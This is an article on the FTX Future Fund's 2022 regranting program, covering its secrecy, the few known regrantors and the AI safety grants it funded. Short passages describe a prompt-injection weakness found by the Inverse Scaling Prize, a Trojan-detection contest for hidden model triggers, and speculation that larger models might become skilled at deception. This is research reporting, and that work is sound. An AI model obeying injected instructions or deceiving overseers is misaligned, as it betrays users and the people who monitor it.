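# FTX Future Fund regrantors and the AI safety projects they funded

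## What a Future Fund regrantor was

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that, for most of 2022, gave money to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Regrantors were people outside its staff who each received a budget from the Fund and had considerable freedom in how to spend it. More than a hundred people were regrantors that year, and some funded work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

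The money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and above all from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He often told journalists that he had gone into finance only to give his earnings away (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). He took that idea from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. When the Future Fund launched in late February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million within the year and thought it could manage as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its interests included AI, biological catastrophe, economic growth and relations between great powers. The team had four members: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined by June. In May, Beckstead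 told the Associated Press that about five people worked at the wider FTX Foundation, and called the arrangement "a bit shoestring" (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*). The five team members resigned together that November as FTX collapsed (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*).

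The Future Fund used regrantors to find projects that its five-person team might miss. On 28 February 2022, leopold and Beckstead (2022) announced in *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program* that the fund was offering "discretionary budgets to independent part-time grantmakers", who would have about six months to use them. ("leopold" was Aschenbrenner's username on the forum where the two posted.) They argued that large funders often miss good opportunities, and that people with their own contacts and expertise would find some of these first. They called the program an experiment and said they wanted a decisive test of whether it worked.

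A regrantor had a budget for recommending grants and investments, but the Future Fund held the money, approved or refused each proposal, and paid the recipient. A grant or investment made this way was called a regrant. Regrantors were not employees of the Fund and had no authority to speak for it.

### The other people who shaped the Fund's grants

The Fund also had grant recommenders, a lighter version of the regrantor role. They could propose grants through a streamlined form, and the Fund gave their proposals some deference, but they had no budget. In its first public update, in June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported more than 50 grant recommenders in one place and more than 60 in another. For a few months, anyone could also suggest a grant through a public form, but the Fund had dropped the form by June because the suggestions were less useful than it had hoped.

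Staff screened regrantors' submissions and also found and made their own grants, which the Fund called staff-led. Advisers had a looser role, mostly helping staff weigh borderline applications from the public. The Fund's launch announcement lists MacAskill as part of the team, while Beaty and Gamboa describe him as an unpaid adviser, but neither role was that of a regrantor.

The public could apply for funding through the open call, which ran from 28 February to 21 March 2022 and drew more than 1,700 applications. The figures below show the three streams as of mid-June, according to the FTX Future Fund's update. The averages are calculated from its totals.

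| Funding stream | Who found the project | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Regrantors | 168 | about $31M | about $185,000 |
| Open call | The applicants themselves | 69 | $26M or $27M (the update has both) | just under $400,000 |
| Staff-led | The Fund's own team | 25 | about $73M | about $2.9M |

Regranting thus accounted for nearly two thirds of the Fund's grants but less than a quarter of its spending. The Fund counted its $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy as staff-led, although Longview makes grants itself and the Fund described the grant as another experiment in regranting, this time through an institution. Longview was not a regrantor in the sense the Fund used for its main program.

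### From a recommendation to a payment

Regrantors acted first and did most of the work. Leopold and Beckstead expected them to come up with all their own ideas, handle all communication with the recipient, and take responsibility for the quality of their work. The recipient could be a friend or colleague. A donor asked about this under the launch post, because several of his best grants had come through personal connections and a strict rule would have blocked them. Leopold replied that regrantors could recommend people they knew, and that a wide network was part of what made a regrantor effective. Regrantors had to disclose any conflict of interest, and the Fund might reject a grant because of one.

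The regrantor then submitted a recommendation, and the staff screened it. In February the Fund said it would look mainly for downside risk, conflicts of interest, and consistency with its charitable mission and tax-exempt status. By June it said it screened for downsides, conflicts of interest and "community effects", meaning roughly what a grant might do to the people and organizations around it. Under both descriptions, the staff looked for reasons to reject a grant rather than reassessing whether the project was a good idea, so they could usually answer within 72 hours. The Fund reported that the screen had caught some harmful or inappropriate proposals, though not many, and acknowledged that it may also have stopped worthwhile ones when the staff were unsure about the risks.

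By May 2022, outsiders were already worried that the Future Fund was spending too quickly and without adequate oversight. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) called these concerns important and reasonable. He was writing about the Fund as a whole, but the concerns apply most strongly to regranting, where staff deferred most.

Once the staff had approved a regrant, the Fund handled the payment to the recipient. The best-documented example of the process is from biosecurity. A regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, thought it promising, and wrote to Leach offering to fund full-time work on biosecurity policy. Leach had a job offer from a law firm and had to answer it soon. The regrantor recommended the grant, the Fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach accepted $175,000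 to research and write at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Fund told this story itself to illustrate why speed mattered, so it shows the program at its best. The Fund left out the regrantor's name, in line with its decision not to publish its list of regrantors.

In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, describes two grants totaling $33,000 that she received in the summer of 2022. They paid for a project to find or train research analysts who could do work like hers. Her regrantor later let her use the leftover money for anything reasonable, which suggests that regrantors could still exercise discretion after making a grant. She remembers "some but not much oversight from FTX". She also remembers FTX telling her that she owed no tax on the grants, which she later saw as the clearest warning sign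 she had ignored.

1Day Sooner, a nonprofit working on pandemic preparedness, received $25,000 from the Future Fund in May 2022. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reports that the wire came from a company called North Dimension Inc., which was later among the more than 130 entities in the FTX bankruptcy. The article does not specify whether the payment was a regrant.

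### Who got a budget, and on what terms

The Fund invited the first regrantors itself, and they formed a pilot group in late February (21 people according to the launch post, 20 according to the June update). Anyone else who wanted a budget had to recommend at least one grant and fill in a short form. People could also nominate somebody they knew. In early April the Fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors.

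Aschenbrenner and Beckstead wanted people with good grant ideas that the Fund would otherwise miss. They looked for relevant expertise, sound judgment about people, and the drive to get projects started. They preferred candidates who lacked easy access to funds or who would learn from the job. They warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would not get a budget.

The FTX Future Fund wrote that it had "in part randomized participation" in the regrantor and grant recommender programs because it wanted to try several versions. In the same update, it also said that a partly random choice would cause less ill feeling among those left out. It did not explain how the draw worked or how many places depended on it. One reader thought the randomization could be used for research, much as economists use the random assignment of judges to cases. If chance had decided who held a budget,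 the Fund could later compare the grants made by different kinds of grantmaker and learn which traits led to better grants. Someone would have had to assess the grants years afterward.

In February the Fund announced regrantor budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June it gave the range as $100,000 to a few million, with more regrantors near the bottom than the top. This suggests that many of those who joined in April got less than the pilot group, though the Fund never said so.

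The Fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grantmaking. Part of the pay depended on whether the Fund later chose to finance projects that the regrantor had seeded. Pay by volume gives people a reason to do unglamorous part-time work, but it also gives them a reason to spend. A bonus tied to later funding counters this by rewarding projects that still look good some months on. The Fund did not publish the rates, so nobody outside can tell how the two incentives balanced. Manifund, a nonprofit that began its own regranting program in 2023, started with volunteers instead. One of its founders said he suspected the Future Fund's scheme of "bad incentives + optics".

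The Fund discouraged but did not rule out grants to organizations that were already standard targets for effective altruist funders. It told regrantors that it was less likely to approve these grants because it mainly wanted to fund new things. Established groups already had the attention of large donors, so a regrantor who sent money to one would have added little that the Fund's own staff could not have done.

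Any money that regrantors had not used would expire after six months. The Fund gave a regrantor more when it was "ready to see more of what they've been doing". By June, some very active regrantors had spent their whole budgets, made grants that the Fund liked, and received new budgets, while more than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

### How much money moved

The Fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial, which was to run until the end of September or into October 2022. In one passage, the Fund says this money was for regrantors and grant recommenders together. By mid-June, about three and a half months into the trial, it counted 168 regrants worth about $31 million. It is unclear whether that count includes grants proposed by recommenders.

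Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more accounted for most of the money, about $23 million. The 110 regrants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million. The large grants raised the average to $185,000, but the typical regrant was small, often a few months' support for one person.

Later accounts have sometimes confused the money set aside with the money spent. In its 2023 announcement, Manifund wrote that the Future Fund "ended up distributing ~$100m over the 6 months of their program". It cited no source for the figure, which matches the amount set aside. To reach it, regrantors would have had to grant about $69 million between mid-June and the end of September, more than twice what they had granted in the preceding period of the same length. That is not impossible, since most of them had joined only in April.

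The Fund's later totals make it look unlikely, however. The Fund had awarded $132 million across all its streams by mid-June and, as Kahn reports, $160 million by 1 September. Kahn does not divide that second figure by stream. If it covered the same three streams as the June figure, the Fund had added only about $28 million over the summer, and regranting could hardly have passed $59 million even if all the new money had been regrants. If the September figure left regrants out, this limit does not apply.

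Nobody seems to have published a later total for regranting alone. In October 2022 a reader asked under the launch post whether the program had ended, and got no reply. That December, another reader, replying to *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (ben.smith, 2022), added up the grants on the Fund's public lists and got $132,745,920, but didn't separate out the regrants. The lists were incomplete, because the Fund updated them quarterly and the next update was due when FTX failed.

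Even the $31 million is the total awarded, and the Fund described some of those awards as "up to" a given amount. A person familiar with the Fund told Bloomberg News that about $90 million of what it had promised, across all its funding streams, would never be paid. It is unknown how much of that was for regrants.

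## Which regrantors are publicly known, and on what evidence

Linchuan Zhang is the only one of the more than 100 people who held Future Fund budgets who can be confidently named and matched to a particular regrant. Zhang was also a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work and had no affiliation with FTX. His regrant was an investment in Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, so it was not an AI safety grant. No comparable evidence connects a named regrantor to any of the AI safety projects.

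The Fund chose to keep the names private. On 1 March 2022, the day after the program launched, forum user BrianTan asked whether the Fund would announce its first 21 regrantors. Three days later, Aschenbrenner replied under the launch post that there were no plans to publish the list "for now". He gave no reason, and the Fund collapsed in November without publishing the list.

### The argument over secrecy

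When the Future Fund (2022) posted its June update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called quinn asked for a list of regrantors sorted by problem area. Quinn wanted, for example, the email address of every regrantor interested in "epistemic institutions", the Fund's label for work such as forecasting.

Jeff Kaufman guessed that a public list would bring regrantors too many requests, and asked whether quinn's next step would be to email everyone on it. He also thought the program was meant to use what regrantors already knew about the people and projects around them, rather than have them spend their days sorting through applications like ordinary grantmakers. Quinn replied that a well-written cold email need not annoy anyone, but conceded that nobody could realistically vet the senders first.

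RyanCarey worried that a public list would make the system easy to game and vulnerable to individual regrantors funding harmful projects on their own. With 100 budgets available, an applicant turned down by one regrantor could try the next, and would need only one to misjudge the project. The Fund's screening would have stopped some of these grants, but a public list would have increased the number that staff had to catch.

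A user called Gavin imagined an applicant reading a grantmaker's whole blog to write them the perfect proposal. Gavin also thought publicity would spoil a regrantor's social life, since any new acquaintance might be after money, and reported that a former grantmaker had moved on partly because of the flattery. Zhang, who posts as Linch, shared the fear but doubted that the problem was clearly worse than the one people already face when they can offer jobs, advice or prestige. Gavin thought it probably was worse, because listening to applicants is part of a grantmaker's job.

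Gavin also listed several drawbacks of secrecy: nepotism, weak accountability, and the effort people put into socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area to get close to funders. Gavin judged these smaller than the drawbacks of publicity, but pointed out that the open call had helped to offset them because strangers could apply. By July the open call had closed, with no plans to reopen it in the next few months, and the public suggestion form was gone too. People without connections now depended on a regrantor or staff member noticing them. Gavin asked how the Fund meant to find such people, but nobody from the Fund answered.

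Gavin suggested a compromise in which a regrantor would anonymously post what they wanted to fund, with an application form attached. This would have let strangers apply without exposing the regrantor to flattery. Another user, aogara, also wanted a compromise, but later edited the comment to say that the Fund's policy seemed reasonable. Zhang encouraged people to apply to the LTFF, which had more capacity to assess applicants than many individual regrantors did.

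In October, Carson Jones asked in a comment on the launch post whether it was appropriate to seek out regrantors. Jones suspected it was not, because the list of regrantors was unpublished, but got no reply. The Future Fund had admitted in the spring that it had been "under-communicating" about its work and that this had contributed to inaccurate speculation.

In January 2023, after FTX's collapse, a critic of effective altruism who posts as CarlaZoeC asked in the comments on *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* who gets to influence the movement's funding, and why outsiders cannot find out. She liked regranting, but as far as she knew, the Future Fund had not collected data on how well it worked. Lukas_Gloor disagreed that effective altruists owed outsiders such answers. He thought it unfair to demand more of people because they were trying to improve the world,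 when apathetic people face no such demands. Another user, bruce, replied that the useful question was whether more openness would help the movement do better.

On that narrower question, CarlaZoeC has the stronger case. Without names, nobody outside the Fund can check whether regrantors who funded their friends made worse grants than those who funded strangers. For the same reason, outside researchers can't use the Fund's partly random selection of participants. Manifund publishes each regrantor's name and the reasons for each grant. When it launched its program in 2023, a commenter noticed that a founder's partner had a $50,000 budget and asked whether this was corrupt. The founder explained that the two were now married, that she worked on the website, and that they both needed budgets to test it. Readers could then judge his answer. The Future Fund's regrantors also had to disclose conflicts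 of interest, but only to the staff.

The arguments for keeping regrantors' names secret were reasonable while the program was running. But nearly all of them apply only to people who still have money to give away, and the Future Fund's regrantors have had none since November 2022. They probably have a different reason to keep quiet now, since few people would want their name attached to money that FTX took from its customers.

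### What is enough to name someone

That association is also a good reason to be strict about evidence. The best evidence is a person's own statement that they were a regrantor. The next best is a first-hand account from a recipient who dealt with them, followed by a report from an established news organization. Any of these is enough to name someone, although each can be wrong about the details.

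Inference is not enough to identify a regrantor. Someone who clearly helped to arrange a Future Fund grant may instead have been a grant recommender, an adviser or a member of staff. Recommenders alone made up roughly a third of the people in the two outside programs. Personal connections are also weak evidence, because the Fund allowed regrantors to support friends and colleagues, and in a small field most people have some connection to most recipients.

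The FTX Future Fund's own publications give only hints about who its regrantors were. In its June update, the Fund quoted several of them anonymously, including one who wrote that "our first grant" had led somebody from the startup world to create a nonprofit. More than one grant might fit that description, and finding the right one would still not reveal who had recommended it.

Recipients also tend not to name their regrantors. Elizabeth, the freelance researcher who received $33,000, refers only to "my regrantor". Another person recalled being approached by an unnamed regrantor who seemed anxious to propose only what the staff would accept.

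### Linchuan Zhang and Manifold Markets

The main evidence about Zhang is a first-hand account by Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold. Zhang had reviewed Manifold's earlier application to the LTFF. Chen recalls that in March 2022, Zhang revealed that he was also a Future Fund regrantor and offered to lead Manifold's seed round.

Zhang offered $250,000 at a valuation cap of $10 million, plus another $750,000 if Manifold could raise the same amount from outside investors. The cap was the highest company value at which the investment would convert into shares, so the first $250,000 would buy roughly 2.5% of the company, or more if later investors valued it below $10 million. To meet the matching condition, the founders had to learn how to pitch to other investors, which Chen appreciated only later. Bankman-Fried marked the signing with an email that read "done!", and his trading firm, Alameda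 Research, received the equity.

This account fits the FTX Future Fund's June update, which lists a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets among its regrants. The two parts of Zhang's offer add up to the same amount. The Fund did not say in the update who recommended the investment.

Two later statements point to Zhang. In the discussion of Manifund's launch, the founder complained about how badly effective altruist funders treated applicants, but made an exception for "the parts that involved Linch funding us". On its own, that remark could refer to the LTFF. In 2026, Manifund published a list of people it would like as regrantors and praised Zhang's "early grant to Manifold Markets", adding that it might be biased. Manifund grew out of Manifold, so these statements and Chen's account come from the same small group of people and are not independent. But that group includes the people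 who received the money, who were well placed to know who had offered it.

When Zhang joined the secrecy debate that July, about four months after making the offer, he wrote about the LTFF and did not mention having a budget.

Manifold also received $500,000 from the Future Fund for prediction markets in which people bet money set aside for charity. Manifold applied for this grant in March, and the Fund's update lists the company among the applicants to the open call, so the grant should not be credited to Zhang. The Fund took eight weeks to decide instead of the usual two. To receive the money, the founders set up a nonprofit, which later became Manifund.

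### People who described their own role

At least one other regrantor has disclosed the role publicly, in the same January 2023 discussion in which CarlaZoeC took part. The commenter warned readers of the resulting bias, and called the program effective altruism's biggest push ever to decentralize funding, but also completely unacceptable because at least some of the money was stolen. The disclosure is credible, since by then the role was more embarrassing than prestigious. The commenter did not mention any particular grant.

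A second person described themselves as a regranter but was, in the Fund's own terms, a grant recommender. They were commenting on *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (Deogin, 2022), which was posted on 16 November 2022, days after the Fund's team resigned, and asked whether a narrow group of funders and thought leaders should control so much of the movement. Commenters disagreed about whether regranting had loosened that control, given that the Fund's staff could veto any proposal. This commenter wrote, "I was a regranter", but explained that they had no budget of their own and could only recommend grants.

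This commenter had proposed 21 grants, and the Fund approved 11 of them. Those 11 accounted for only 32% of the money requested, so the average rejected proposal was more than twice as large as the average approved one. The commenter understood that people with their own budgets faced a lower bar. If so, using "regrantor" for both roles obscures a practical difference between them.

Zhang and the January commenter account for only two of the more than 100 regrantors. Others may have mentioned the role on a personal website or CV. Neither the press nor the court records of the FTX bankruptcy appear to have named any regrantors.

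### Mistaken and unproven names

A machine-compiled database mistakenly lists Leopold Aschenbrenner as a Future Fund regrantor. He belonged to the Fund's own team, and the Fund did not employ its regrantors. The mistake may have arisen because he later became a regrantor at Manifund. Avital Balwit could also be mistaken for a Future Fund regrantor, because she worked for the Fund and appears on Manifund's 2026 list.

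The same database lists Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, as a regrantor. No known statement by Sempere or a recipient supports this, so the claim remains unproven. Sempere's website hosts a copy of the Effective Altruism Forum, including the Fund's posts about regranting, so a program that gathers names from web pages could easily have connected him with the subject, though this is only a guess.

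It is unclear whether Ozzie Gooen was a regrantor. Commenting on Manifund's launch, he compared the LTFF's way of making decisions with what he had learned from "seeing the FTX regrantor program". He could have seen it as a regrantor, but he could equally have seen it as a recipient, because the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which he runs, received a $200,000 regrant to develop a programming language for making estimates.

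Several well-known AI safety researchers have been regrantors at Manifund, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI. Manifund had different donors and chose its own regrantors, so having a budget there is not evidence of having had one at the Future Fund in 2022. On his Manifund profile, Gleave mentions managing grants at the LTFF from February 2020 to January 2022, just before the Future Fund launched, but does not mention the Future Fund. He refers readers to his CV for a fuller account, so the omission does not prove that he had no part in it, but the profile gives no grounds for calling him a Future Fund regrantor.

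## The AI safety projects funded through regranting

The Future Fund published the recipients and amounts of many of its AI safety regrants, but not who had recommended them. In late July 2022, its public list contained 46 regrants worth about $14.5 million. About 20 of them, worth about $7.5 million, were for AI safety. Two thirds of that money went to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant, in one $5 million award.

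The wording of an entry shows whether it was a regrant. Entries for regrants usually began "This regrant will support", while those for most of the Fund's other grants began "We recommended a grant". The Fund did not label any entry as AI safety, so the count of 20 is based on the descriptions. Some amounts were upper limits.

| Type | Regrants on the public list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations and research projects | Ought $5,000,000; Olle Häggström at Chalmers University $380,000; Modeling Transformative AI Risks $272,000; AI Impacts $250,000; agent foundations research at ALTER $200,000; Apart Research $95,000 | $6,197,000 |
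| Training | ML Safety Scholars $490,000; summer residency in Berkeley $60,000 | $550,000 |
| Prizes and competitions | Inverse Scaling Prize $250,000; MineRL BASALT $155,000; Trojan Detection Challenge $50,000; AI Risk Public Materials Competition $40,000; robustness prizes at ECCV $30,000 | $525,000 |
| Individuals | David Xu $50,000; Aidan O'Gara $46,000; Andi Peng $42,600; Thomas Kwa $37,500; Aaron Scher $28,500; Kris Shrishak $28,000 | $232,600 |
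| Policy | Everett Smith, for a retreat on governing AI, $35,000 | $35,000 |
| All 20 | | $7,539,600 |

Five of the 20 projects (AI Impacts, MineRL BASALT, the Trojan Detection Challenge, the ECCV prizes and the policy retreat) are debatable inclusions because their descriptions do not mention safety, alignment or risks from AI. Excluding them would lower the total only slightly, to about $7 million. The largest borderline case is a $1 million regrant to the Federation of American Scientists for three years of work on high-skill immigration and AI policy. The table omits it because the Fund did not specify how much of the work would concern AI. Including it would raise the table's total to about $8.5 million.

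The public list omits many AI regrants. By mid-June the FTX Future Fund had counted 60 regrants in its "Artificial Intelligence" category, worth about $11 million. They included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. None of these appears on the list, where the smallest regrant is $25,000. The list must also omit other AI regrants, because even if the Fund counted the Federation's $1 million as AI, roughly $2.5 million is missing, several times what the student grants could have totaled.

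### Research grants

Ought received $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The Fund justified the grant as safety work by citing "process-based systems", in which people supervise the steps an AI takes toward an answer instead of judging only the answer. This could matter once AI systems do work whose results people cannot easily check. But Elicit was also a useful product, and someone who doubts the argument about supervision could reasonably call the grant a software investment. The other 19 regrants total about $2.5 million.

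AI Impacts, a research group, was to receive up to $250,000 to repeat a much-cited 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. It ran the new survey in 2022, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023, but neither fact shows how much of the promised money had arrived.

The regrant to ALTER, an academic research and advocacy organization, was meant to pay a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy for one and a half to three years. Kosoy studies alignment through the mathematical theory of learning, and few people can judge this work. The LTFF separately gave her $100,000, and its evaluator, Oliver Habryka, admitted that he had engaged little with her central research and had found nobody who could explain it simply. He relied mostly on references and on her contributions to other discussions, according to the LTFF's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang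 and colleagues, 2023). A regrantor who understood the mathematics would have been better able to judge the work, but there is no public evidence that this one did.

Modeling Transformative AI Risks was an attempt to build a quantitative model of how the dangers from AI and the possible responses to them relate to each other. Its $272,000 grant was for two researchers, one or two assistants and a consulting firm. Häggström's grant covered research on statistical arguments about existential risk, along with supervision, outreach and policy work on AI. Apart Research was a new organization that planned to share research ideas and teaching materials and bring newcomers into the field. It soon began running hackathons.

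The six individual grants were mostly for a few months' work, and the Fund seems to have had no standard rate. Kwa's grant came to $12,500 a month for three months, and Xu's to about $8,300 a month for six. Peng's $42,600 covered four months of salary and computing costs. O'Gara, an undergraduate, was to receive a salary, computing costs and a scholarship while working on language model safety. Shrishak's grant was for applying cryptography to AI safety research.

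### ML Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022 to teach undergraduates enough machine learning to begin safety research. Students worked remotely through public university courses on machine learning and deep learning, then took a safety course from Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. In *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, posted on 4 May, TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) thanked the regranting program for the money but did not name a regrantor. The regrant must have been arranged quickly, because the project manager, Thomas Woodside, explained in the comments that the team had seen the need for the program only a few weeks earlier.

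Each student's stipend was $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. Full stipends for 100 students would have used $450,000 of the $490,000 available.

Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many students had not believed the warning that the course would take 30 to 40 hours a week. Others left for personal or family reasons, or wanted to spend the time on something else. The staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which Woodside had not expected from people involved in effective altruism. He thought the stipends had probably made cheating more common but were still worth paying, since most graduates said they could not have taken part without them.

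If the whole grant was spent, the program cost about $7,800 per graduate. In the final survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said the opposite. However, the survey left out everyone who had quit, and graduates had to complete it to receive their last payment. About 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, so the program mainly trained people who were already interested. They got about two weeks of safety teaching instead of the planned three because the deep learning material was so demanding.

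Woodside planned a later survey of students' careers for the following spring and called it "the real test", but the program had ended by then. In May 2023, one of the organizers confirmed in a comment on the original announcement that the program would not run that year, although a shorter safety course was available for people who already knew machine learning.

The money seems to have arrived. The program finished before FTX collapsed, and Woodside thanked the regranting program for its support without mentioning a shortfall.

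### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger, but on some tasks larger models do worse, which is called inverse scaling. A team based mainly at New York University launched a contest to find such tasks, on the theory that they often reveal a flaw in what models learn from training. For example, a model trained to predict text written by people may learn to repeat their misconceptions.

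The regrant of $250,000 matched the advertised prize pool, which consisted of one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples of a task and results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organizers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one family of models. The people they paid to check the answers in the winning tasks agreed with at least 98% of them.

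*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world.

One winning task, Memo Trap, asked models to end a famous quotation differently. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Another, Hindsight Neglect, showed models a series of bets in which good bets always won and bad ones always lost. It then asked about a bad bet that had happened to win, and larger models tended to call it a good decision. In a third, models had to copy or capitalize sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. Performance improved with size at first, but the largest models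 obeyed the instructions more often. Attackers can exploit this weakness, called prompt injection.

Many of the other trends reversed when researchers tested larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks got worse as models grew and then improved. McKenzie and colleagues put the number at seven, but noted that on three of these the largest models still did worse than the smallest. Showing the model one worked example removed the downward trend on every task. GPT-4, released in 2023, got Hindsight Neglect almost entirely right. Participants at a hackathon run by Apart Research found that asking models to think step by step eliminated many of the failures, so one regrant had helped to test the results of another.

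These reversals weaken the idea that the contest had found lasting defects in language models. One commenter on the winners' announcement called the tasks "fairly weird niche attacks", but also thought the reversals could be bad for safety. If a model's first attempts at deception are clumsy, people may conclude that deception is easy to manage, and then be unprepared when a larger model becomes good at it. The contest did not demonstrate this, but it did show that a trend among small models can be a poor guide to large ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later extended the idea to models that reason before they answer, with tasks on which more reasoning makes them less accurate.

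Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, appears to have replaced the Future Fund's money. In August 2022, the organizers credited the Future Fund with the prize pool in a call for entries on LINGUIST List, a site for linguists. The contest closed on 27 October, about two weeks before FTX went bankrupt. In their 2023 paper, McKenzie and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding the prize and do not mention the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy recommended $49,500 for the contest, paid to the research nonprofit FAR AI.

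Eleven third prizes should have cost $55,000. The difference may be due to winners who could not accept money, since *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, by McKenzie, Lyzhov, Pieler and colleagues, promised payment only to eligible winners. If the Future Fund paid nothing, its regrant still helped attract entries by letting the organizers advertise $250,000 in prizes, and Open Philanthropy spent only a fifth of that to replace it. Neither the call for entries nor the paper names a regrantor.

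### MineRL BASALT and the other competitions

MineRL BASALT was a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to build AI agents for the video game Minecraft. It set four tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. The organizers wanted teams to start with an existing model and improve it with human feedback. The competition is relevant to safety because many things people want from AI are just as hard to score.

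Sixty-three teams made 504 submissions, up from 37 teams and 271 submissions the year before. But the number of teams that beat the organizers' baselines rose only from 10 to 11, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues concluded in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) that most of the growth had probably come from less experienced entrants.

Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better. On a normalized scale, the winning team averaged 0.73, while two expert human players scored 2.17 and 2.43. The winners used machine learning for part of each task and hand-written scripts for the rest. To build the house, they scripted the steps for making pillars, walls and doors. Another team, KAIROS, followed the organizers' intentions more closely by having people compare videos of its agent and training the agent on their preferences. KAIROS scored slightly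 below the baseline but won a research prize.

The prizes described by Milani and colleagues add up to about $20,000. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* had also advertised a $100,000 "Blue Sky" award for especially surprising results, but the retrospective does not report a winner. The regrant was for $155,000, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative administered it. Milani and colleagues thank the FTX Future Fund, Microsoft, Encultured AI and AI Journal for funding, which suggests that at least some of the regrant arrived. They do not break down the contributions or name a regrantor.

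The smaller competitions included the Trojan Detection Challenge, also at NeurIPS, where entrants had to work out whether someone had given a neural network a hidden trigger that would suddenly change its behavior. Three prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference, were for papers on making AI systems harder to fool. The AI Risk Public Materials Competition was for better explanations of existential risk from AI for a general audience.

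### Grants that were not regrants

The Future Fund also supported many AI safety projects outside the regranting program, which are easy to mistake for regrants. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for alignment research through the open call. AI Safety Camp received $290,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received $2 million. These two grants were not regrants either, but the public list does not show whether they came from the open call or from staff.

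You can't reliably tell whether a grant was a regrant from its size or recipient. The Fund awarded Claudia Shi, a PhD student working on AI safety at Columbia, $100,000 for research assistants through one of its other streams, though the grant's purpose was similar to that of the individual regrants. ALTER received both the $200,000 regrant for the mathematician and a separate $320,000 grant for the organization's wider work, which was not a regrant.

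The Fund also announced a contest of its own, with prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its assumptions about the future of AI. After the collapse, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. He suggested that entrants submit their work to a contest Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

SERI MATS, a training program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, is also likely to cause confusion because its eight-week program ran at around the same time as ML Safety Scholars. It received $316,000 in June 2022, but Bergal and colleagues list this among the LTFF's own grants.

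## How regranting affected the AI safety field in 2022 and after

Regrantors found most of the AI projects that the Future Fund supported in its first few months. How much this changed the field depends on what would have happened without the grants. Two grants of the same size could have very different effects. A researcher who would have found another funder a month later gained only a month, while one who would otherwise have gone into advertising may have gained a new career.

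By mid-June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 76 AI grants worth about $20 million. Regrantors had recommended 60 of them, worth about $11 million. Another 15, worth about $5 million in total, came from the open call, and one grant of about $5 million came from staff. Ought's $5 million award makes up nearly half of the regranting total. The other 59 regrants were worth about $6 million, not much more than the 15 open call grants.

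The LTFF supported many of the same kinds of people, so its grants are a useful comparison. Bergal and colleagues report that it made 327 grants worth about $12.6 million from January 2022 to April 2023, though they also give totals of $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid. Regrantors committed almost as much to AI in three and a half months as the LTFF gave to all its areas in sixteen months. However, the Future Fund's figure is for awards, not payments, and neither figure includes Open Philanthropy's own grants, so regranting's share of all AI safety funding was smaller than this comparison suggests.

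### Would the projects have happened anyway?

The best evidence that regrantors made a difference is that the Future Fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants. More than 30 regrants, from $1,450 to $175,000, went to people who were learning skills or changing careers, several of them in AI safety. A central fund can easily miss a student with no track record, and if even a few such people stay in the field, the effect could outlast the grant by decades. The Fund saw "promising signs" that regranting was bringing in new people, but thought it was too early to tell.

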